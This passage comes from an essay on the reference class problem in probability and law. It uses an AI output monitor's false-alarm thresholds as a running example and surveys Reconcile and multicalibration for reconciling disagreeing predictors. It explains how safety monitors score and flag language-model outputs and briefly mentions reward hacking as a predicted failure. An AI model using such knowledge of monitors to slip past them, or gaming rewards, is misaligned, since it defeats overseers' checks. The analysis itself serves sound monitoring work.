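- A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. "A model answering in Portuguese" and "a model answering a coding question" describe different set-ups, even when both describe the same event.
- Subjective probability is a person's degree of belief. If beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, a person may believe that the chance is 1 percent or 17 percent, and the theory offers no guidance. If beliefs should also match known frequencies, the person has to decide which ones.

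A subjectivist can therefore avoid the problem only by giving no advice about what to believe. Devanesan raises a similar objection in medicine in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023). Jonathan Fuller had proposed treating the probability for a patient as a degree of belief about that individual. Devanesan replies that a doctor still has to decide which objective considerations should determine the belief.

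Hájek divides the problem in two. The metaphysical problem is whether an event has a single probability or only probabilities relative to different classes. He answers it by treating conditional probability as basic. The probability of a high score is then 3 percent given that a benign reply is in Portuguese and 0.5 percent given that it concerns coding. Both can be true, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another.

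The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities should guide belief and action. Hájek acknowledges that his answer to the metaphysical problem leaves this one open. The usual advice is to use everything known about the case, which for the monitored reply includes at least its language and task. But the operator has only 12 records that match on both. Also matching on conversation length and programming language would leave fewer, and matching in every respect would leave only the reply itself.

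### Narrow classes and precise estimates

Paul Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* (2017) gives a reason to prefer narrower classes when their frequencies are known exactly. Forecasts based on the frequencies in narrower classes are then the most accurate on average, by every proper scoring rule (a measure of accuracy that rewards reporting the true probability).

An earlier example had a false-positive rate of 3 percent for chats and 23 percent for coding sessions, which made up a tenth of benign traffic. Someone who predicts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for every benign case has an average squared error of $0.05\times0.95=0.0475$. Predicting 3 percent for chats and 23 percent for coding sessions lowers this to

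$$0.9(0.03\times0.97)+0.1(0.23\times0.77)\approx0.0439$$

This argument does not cover a frequency estimated from 12 cases. When the narrow class's frequency is imprecise, Thorn suggests inferring a more precise one from the broad class. If 3 percent of Portuguese replies score high, most large groups of Portuguese replies have a share near 3 percent. For example, about 95 percent of all possible groups of 1,000 have a share between 2 and 4 percent. Without better information about the coding replies, 3 percent is a reasonable estimate for them too, and the operator no longer has to choose between the two classes.

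The weakness of counting all possible groups is that it treats coding replies as an arbitrary group. A monitor may respond differently to program code than to other text, and the count gives that possibility very little weight.

Christian Wallmann argues in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference* (2017) that both Thorn's method and the rules of Kyburg and Teng can give unreasonable probabilities. The monitored reply is one example under Kyburg's rules. If two of the 12 replies have high scores, the answer is the Portuguese interval, just as it would be without the 12 replies. A third high score moves the answer from about 3 percent to somewhere between 5.5 and 57.2 percent, because the interval for the narrow class then conflicts with the Portuguese interval and replaces it.

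Wallmann proposes a Bayesian analysis of the data from the narrowest class, which starts from a prior distribution and updates it on those data. A simplified version shows how this avoids the jump. Suppose the operator starts from the Portuguese share of 3 percent and gives it as much weight as 100 cases. Adding the 12 replies gives

$$\frac{3+2}{100+12}\approx4.5\%$$

and a third high score would raise this only to 5.4 percent. With a starting weight of ten cases, the first estimate would be 10.5 percent, and with a weight of 1,000 it would be 3.2 percent. The right weight depends on how much the tasks within a language usually differ, which the operator could estimate from languages with more data.

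However, the operator also has to choose which broader class to start from. If the operator starts with the coding share of 0.5 percent and gives it a weight of 1,000, the estimate is 0.7 percent and the monitor flags the reply. The Bayesian method works well when a narrow class conflicts with one broader class, but here two broader classes give different starting shares.

### Choosing a class as choosing a statistical model

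*Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem* (Cheng, 2009) previews a solution for courts, and the longer *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* develops it. Cheng treats each reference class as part of a statistical model. Comparing a reply with all traffic uses a model with one rate for everything, while comparing it with replies in the same language uses one with a separate rate for each language. Statisticians already have methods for choosing between models, and courts could use them.

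One such method is the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

$$\mathrm{AIC}=2k-2\ln L$$

Here $k$ is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data, and $L$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. A lower AIC is better. Dividing the data more finely never makes the best fit worse, but each additional quantity adds 2 to the AIC, so a finer division lowers the AIC only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh that increase.

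For the 100,000 records, the two main candidates both use language and task. One has a separate rate for each of the four combinations (Portuguese or not, coding or not) and estimates that a Portuguese coding reply has a 16.7 percent probability of a high score. The other needs only three quantities because it assumes that Portuguese multiplies the odds of a high score by the same factor whatever the task. It estimates 1.4 percent.

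The model with four rates fits better by 6.6 on the scale of $2\ln L$. AIC selects it because the penalty for its one extra quantity is only 2. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), an equally standard method, sets the penalty for each quantity at $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of records. With 100,000 records that penalty is 11.5, which is larger than the improvement in fit, so BIC selects the simpler model. Models that use only language, only task or neither do worse by both criteria. The monitor therefore passes the reply under AIC and flags it under BIC.

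Statisticians usually recommend AIC for accurate prediction and BIC for finding the true model, if it is among the candidates. Prediction seems closer to what the operator wants, but both criteria measure how well a model fits all 100,000 records, and neither directly measures its accuracy on the 12 that are Portuguese coding replies.

The simpler model's estimate of 1.4 percent combines information from Portuguese replies on other tasks with information from coding replies in other languages, so it also isn't the frequency in any of the four classes. This is an advantage over Reichenbach's and Salmon's rules, which require selecting one class. But the estimate depends on an assumption about how the effects of language and task combine, and the only direct evidence about that comes from the 12 replies.

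James Franklin replied to Cheng in 2010 with *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*. He argues that a feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it, and that the ideal class contains the cases that share all the relevant features of the case in question. Feature selection methods can then identify the relevant features. This gives a principled reason to ignore the colour of a house owner's eyes when estimating the price of the house. In the monitoring example, though, language and task are both relevant, so the ideal class is the one with 12 records, and the operator must still choose between a narrow class and a precise estimate.

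Model selection also compares only the models that someone has proposed, using only the features that someone has recorded. Cheng thinks this is less of a problem in court, where a judge only has to choose between the classes that the two sides propose. A company that runs a monitor usually has no opponent with a reason to propose a better class. Even with an opponent, the method would have had limited use in Shonubi's case, because the data did not include the trip numbers that Finkelstein needed to test his theory.

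Other algorithms reconcile conflicting predictions across many cases at once, but they do not determine the one correct probability for a particular reply.

### Whether it is fair to judge a person by a class

Even if everyone agreed on the right class and the right probability, a court could still refuse to treat other people's conduct as grounds for punishing someone. Kotsoglou (2022) argues in *The Specific Evidence Rule* that requiring specific evidence is a political decision that reflects respect for a person's autonomy and dignity and does not follow from any scientific claim about statistics.

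Kotsoglou discusses an example that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid, and the organisers issued no tickets. The probability that a given spectator did not pay is 50.1 percent. If civil courts need only a probability above 50 percent, the organisers could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid. Rejecting every claim would cause slightly more errors, 501 instead of 499. Someone who still thinks the claims should fail must care about something besides the number of errors, such as whether the court has any reason to single out the person it is judging.

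The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* treats such puzzles and the reference class problem as separate challenges to the view that legal proof is a matter of probability. The rodeo example supports this separation, because the verdict seems wrong even though no one disputes the class or the frequency.

Shonubi's final sentence is hard to defend as an estimate of how much heroin he smuggled. The appeal court accepted that he had smuggled heroin on eight trips, then ordered a sentence that counted the drugs from only one. If that finding is right, zero is certainly too low an estimate for the other seven trips. *Shonubi case as an example of the legal system's failure* (Gastwirth, Freidlin and Miao, 2000) presents the case as a failure to appreciate statistical evidence.

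But Newman described the demand for specific evidence as a safeguard against the guidelines, which punished uncharged conduct as severely as if the defendant had been convicted of it. He was not trying to estimate the most probable quantity. A judge can accept that Shonubi probably imported more than a kilogram and still hold that the state should not imprison him for it without better proof.

Weinstein agreed that the shorter sentence was just, but he objected that the appeals court had reached it by inventing a category of evidence, when the federal rules generally admit anything relevant. He wrote that the law can make proof harder for reasons of policy, as the US Constitution does by requiring two witnesses or a confession in open court for a treason conviction, but he found no such policy in the appeal rulings. This seems unfair to Newman, who had explained his reason at some length,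 though no statute contains the rule.

An operator can use group statistics in two ways that raise different questions of fairness. Comparing a Portuguese reply with benign Portuguese replies corrects for the monitor's tendency to give Portuguese text high scores, without assuming that Portuguese speakers are more or less likely to misuse the model. If the operator instead noticed that attacks were more common from one country and lowered the threshold for everyone there, honest users would face more false alarms because of other people's attacks. Those users could reasonably complain even if the figures were accurate.

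The consequences of a flag matter too. If a flag sends a reply to a human reviewer, the statistics determine which replies get reviewed, and the reviewer can judge the reply by its content. Suspending the user's account on the score alone skips that review, which leaves the user in much the same position as Shonubi after his second sentencing.

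## When two reference classes give one case different probabilities

Suppose two analysts use the 100,000 benign records from the example of the Portuguese coding question to predict how often replies score as high as the new one. The first groups the records by language and finds a rate of 3 percent for Portuguese and 0.96 percent for everything else. The second groups them by task and finds a rate of 0.5 percent for coding and 1.13 percent for everything else. Their predictions for the new reply differ by a factor of six, but both sets of predictions have an average squared error of 0.0099 over all the records, so accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer either.

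Machine-learning researchers use the term predictive multiplicity when models that are about equally accurate disagree about individual cases. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) connects this with the reference class problem, in which different classes give the same person different frequencies. In both situations, the data do not settle the individual's probability, because they usually contain at most one person with any exact set of characteristics.

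Anyone can average a model's predicted probabilities over a large group and compare the average with how often the event happened. If two models disagree about many cases, this comparison will show that at least one is wrong and suggest how to improve it.

### How Reconcile works

The algorithm that Roth and colleagues built on this idea, Reconcile, needs two models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and a set of cases with known outcomes. Two predictions disagree if they differ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The algorithm stops when the models disagree on less than a share $\alpha$ of cases. Until then, it repeats four steps:

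1. Find the cases where the models disagree, and separate those where model A's prediction is higher from those where model B's is.
2. In each of these two groups, compare each model's average prediction with the share of cases in which the outcome occurred.
3. Pick the group and model with the largest squared gap, weighted by the size of the group.
4. Add the gap to all of that model's predictions in the group, so that their average matches the outcomes.

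The separation in step 1 keeps opposite disagreements from cancelling out. If A were 30 points higher on half of the cases and 30 points lower on the rest, the two averages could be identical.

Suppose two monitors estimate the probability that an output is harmful. For 200 of 2,000 outputs, monitor A gives 10 percent and monitor B gives 40 percent. Reviewers label the 200 outputs and find that 70, or 35 percent, are harmful. A is 25 points too low and B is 5 points too high, so Reconcile raises A's predictions for this group to 35 percent. The monitors now differ by 5 points, which counts as agreement if $\epsilon$ is 20 points.

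The correction lowers A's average squared error on the group from $0.35(0.9)^2+0.65(0.1)^2=0.29$ to $0.35(0.65)^2+0.65(0.35)^2=0.2275$. The difference, 0.0625, is the square of the 25-point gap.

This holds in general. If a case has prediction $f$ and outcome $y$ (1 or 0), adding $\Delta$ to the prediction lowers its squared error by

$$(f-y)^2-(f+\Delta-y)^2=2\Delta(y-f)-\Delta^2$$

The average of $y-f$ over the group is the gap $\Delta$, so the average reduction is $2\Delta^2-\Delta^2=\Delta^2$. If the group contains a share $\mu$ of all cases, the model's overall error falls by $\mu\Delta^2$, or 0.00625 in the example. Individual predictions can still get worse, as when A's predictions for the 130 harmless outputs in the group rose from 10 to 35 percent.

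### How many rounds and how many labels

The number of rounds is limited because each one uses up some of the models' error:

1. While the algorithm is running, the models disagree on at least a share $\alpha$ of cases. At least half of these disagreements go in one direction, so one group has a share of at least $\alpha/2$.
2. The models' average predictions for that group differ by more than $\epsilon$. The observed rate must therefore be at least $\epsilon/2$ away from one of them.
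3. Correcting the worst gap lowers that model's squared error by at least $(\alpha/2)(\epsilon/2)^2=\alpha\epsilon^2/8$. Reconcile rounds its corrections to a grid, which can cost up to half of this gain.
4. Squared error cannot fall below zero. If the models start with errors $B_1$ and $B_2$, the number of rounds $T$ satisfies

$$T\le\frac{16\,(B_1+B_2)}{\alpha\epsilon^2}$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, $\epsilon=0.2$ and a starting error of 0.2 for each model, the limit is 3,200 rounds.

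The labelled cases must be new to both models, since a model may fit its own training data and still be wrong about other cases. Roth and colleagues show that the number needed grows roughly as $1/(\alpha^3\epsilon^2)$. They call this remarkably small because it does not depend on how complicated the models are or how many features describe each case. The expression equals 200,000 for the same tolerances, but it leaves out large constants. With those included, their theorem requires more than 50 million cases to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that the models disagree on less than 10 percent of the population.

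### Agreement without a true probability

Two models can agree on a probability and both be wrong. Roth and colleagues compare a world in which every day has a 50 percent chance of rain with one in which God chose the wet days at random before time began. We can't use weather records to tell these worlds apart. In the second world, the true probability of rain each day is 0 or 1, so two forecasters who always predict 50 percent are both wrong, even though they have no disagreement to reconcile.

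Multicalibration is a stricter test for a single model. A model is calibrated if the outcome occurs in about 30 percent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30 percent, and likewise for every other probability. A multicalibrated model meets this condition within each of many groups, which may overlap. This is roughly the equivalent, for predicted probabilities, of using group-conditional thresholds to control false-alarm rates. Algorithms for multicalibration correct a model group by group, as Reconcile does, but someone has to list the groups beforehand, whereas Reconcile gets its groups from the disagreements.

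Even a multicalibrated model need not give the true probability for an individual. The models that AIC and BIC selected in the earlier example both match the number of high scores in all traffic, in Portuguese replies and in coding replies. But for a Portuguese coding reply, AIC's model gives a 16.7 percent probability of a high score, and BIC's simpler model gives 1.4 percent. A full multicalibration test would also compare predictions with outcomes among the 12 Portuguese coding records, where the simpler model fits badly. However, the usual measure of error weights each group's mismatch by the group's share of cases, so a mismatch on 12 of 2,000 Portuguese records adds little to the measured error.

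Perfect multicalibration for every possible group, including groups of one, would determine each individual's probability. But Roth and colleagues point out that checking it would require many observations of every kind of individual.

Another example is Kasey, one of the 1 percent of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. A panel of experts could review such cases, or the decision-maker could use whichever prediction is better for Kasey. Either policy is practical because few people are in this position. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) similarly suggests checking where disagreements fall relative to the decision threshold and possibly resolving them in the person's favour.

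However, the remaining disagreements could all fall on one small group. For a class that makes up a share $\mu$ of cases, the average predictions of two reconciled models can differ by up to $\alpha/\mu+\epsilon$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this limit is 3 percentage points for a class with half of all traffic and 51 points for Portuguese replies, which make up 2 percent of traffic.

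### Tests on real data

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested Reconcile on five public datasets: Adult (people's incomes), COMPAS (criminal defendants), Communities and Crime (local rates of violent crime), German Credit (loan applicants) and the American Community Survey (incomes, house moves and commuting times in Florida). They trained pairs of simple models, such as decision trees and logistic regressions. The two models in each pair had squared errors within 0.05 of each other, but their predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5 percent of cases.

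In 4,517 runs, Reconcile took at most seven rounds, while the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. It used a fifth of each dataset for the corrections, which is only 200 cases for German Credit and about 20,000 for the largest survey task. On separate test data, disagreement fell to zero in nearly all runs, and accuracy generally improved.

Behzad and colleagues overstate the result when they say the models then agreed completely. They counted a disagreement only when predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points, so predictions of 1 and 20 percent would count as agreement. That tolerance is far too wide for a monitor that looks for rare harms.

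Other tests paired a model with one that made random predictions for people from the second-largest racial group. After reconciliation, the second model was almost as accurate for that group as the first. This is encouraging for operators with one monitor that works well in a particular language and another that does not, provided the group of cases in that language is large enough.

With more than two models, the result depends on the order in which Reconcile processes them. On the Adult dataset, one order gave a final squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. Reconcile therefore removes the need to choose between two models, but with more than two, the final probabilities are still somewhat arbitrary.

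Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, used a stricter tolerance of 0.05 and reconciled 25 models at once. Their variant starts with the pairs that disagree most and moves the worse model in each pair towards both the observed outcomes and the average prediction of all 25. On Adult, COMPAS and two of the survey tasks, it reduced the disagreement rate by 90.5 to 99.8 percent.

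The predictions became only slightly more accurate locally. Their average distance from the outcomes of the 30 most similar labelled cases fell by 1.3 to 5.1 percent. If all the models share a bias, their predictions agree and Reconcile makes no corrections. Monitors from the same model family might share faults like this. Haghighat and colleagues reduced the distance by 6 to 14 percent by also correcting each model against the outcomes of nearby cases, but this made the predictions somewhat less accurate overall.

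### Whether calibration dissolves the problem

In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) argues that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem". On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Even the 1/6 for a die comes from a method that uses the die's symmetry and ignores how someone throws it. An event has no probability apart from such methods, so there is no correct class to discover.

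A method is useful if it is calibrated on the sets of events that matter to the person using it. Höltgen defines this for any finite set of events as

$$\sum_i p_i=\sum_i y_i$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of event $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The predictions then add up to the number of events that occur, although they do not show which ones will.

The language and task tables both correctly predict 1,000 high scores in the 100,000 records. Among Portuguese replies, the language table correctly predicts 60, while the task table predicts about 22. Among coding replies, the task table correctly predicts 100, while the language table predicts about 192. An operator deciding how many Portuguese-speaking reviewers to hire should use the language table, and one hiring programmers should use the task table.

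Höltgen objects to Hájek's view that probabilities are relative to a class, because a class alone does not determine a probability. Two mortality tables can give different death rates for 50-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, so a probability depends on the whole method, including its data. This correction is reasonable for estimated probabilities, but Hájek could reply that the tables are two estimates of the same conditional probability.

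Hájek left open which probability should guide action. Höltgen proposes choosing a method that is expected to be calibrated on the sets of interest. That works well for an operator who makes thousands of similar decisions and cares about the totals. It helps less with the single Portuguese coding reply, which belongs to both sets. The two statistical models are calibrated on both sets, but they give this reply probabilities of 1.4 and 16.7 percent, on opposite sides of the operator's 2 percent limit.

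Höltgen accepts that we can't expect calibration when someone makes only a few high-stakes decisions, and suggests judging policies instead of single decisions. Good calibration in the past gives some reason to trust the next prediction if the new case comes from a similar population. Calibration improves the choice of reference class by tying it to a purpose, but whoever chooses the policy must still decide which groups it should be calibrated on, and someone whose account is suspended under it may reasonably ask why those groups were the right ones.

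### Labels for a monitor

None of these studies tests Reconcile on activation monitors, so its use there is an inference. Behzad and colleagues argue that the type of data doesn't matter because the algorithm works only with predictions. That is true of the calculation, but a monitor's operator also needs the outcomes.

An anomaly detector built from benign data has no examples of harmful outputs, so if the operator ran Reconcile on that data, the observed rate of harm would be zero in every group. In the example with two monitors, the algorithm would lower B's estimate from 40 percent to zero, although B was nearly right. Neither a Mahalanobis distance nor a conformal p-value is a probability of harm, so the operator would first have to convert these scores into probabilities, which also requires labels.

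Labelling a random sample from the group where two monitors disagree may be practical. With 100 labels, the operator could estimate a harm rate of 35 percent to within about 9 points, which is enough to show that 10 percent is too low. The sample must include outputs that neither monitor flagged. Rare harms require much smaller tolerances, which make the theoretical requirement impractical. With $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ both at 0.01, $1/(\alpha^3\epsilon^2)$ is ten billion, though the tests suggest that far fewer cases might be enough.

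The closest work on language models is *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), which applies multicalibration to predictions of hallucinations, safety violations and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). It adjusts the probabilities from an existing predictor, such as a language model that checks answers, to match outcomes across groups of prompts and responses.

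Benign data are enough to estimate how often a benign output scores high, because the outcome is then the score itself, which the operator can observe without any harmful examples. Suppose a fresh set of benign records has the same rates as the original 100,000, and the operator sets both $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ to 1 percent. The language and task tables disagree on all Portuguese replies. Of these replies, 3 percent score high, but the task table predicts an average of 1.1 percent. Reconcile adds 1.9 percentage points to the task table's predictions for Portuguese, which raises its prediction for the coding reply from 0.5 to 2.4 percent.

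The language table still gives 3 percent, so both figures are now above the 2 percent limit and the monitor passes the reply. Neither figure is close to the 16.7 percent rate among the 12 records that match on both language and task. Reconcile stops anyway because those records make up only 0.012 percent of the traffic.
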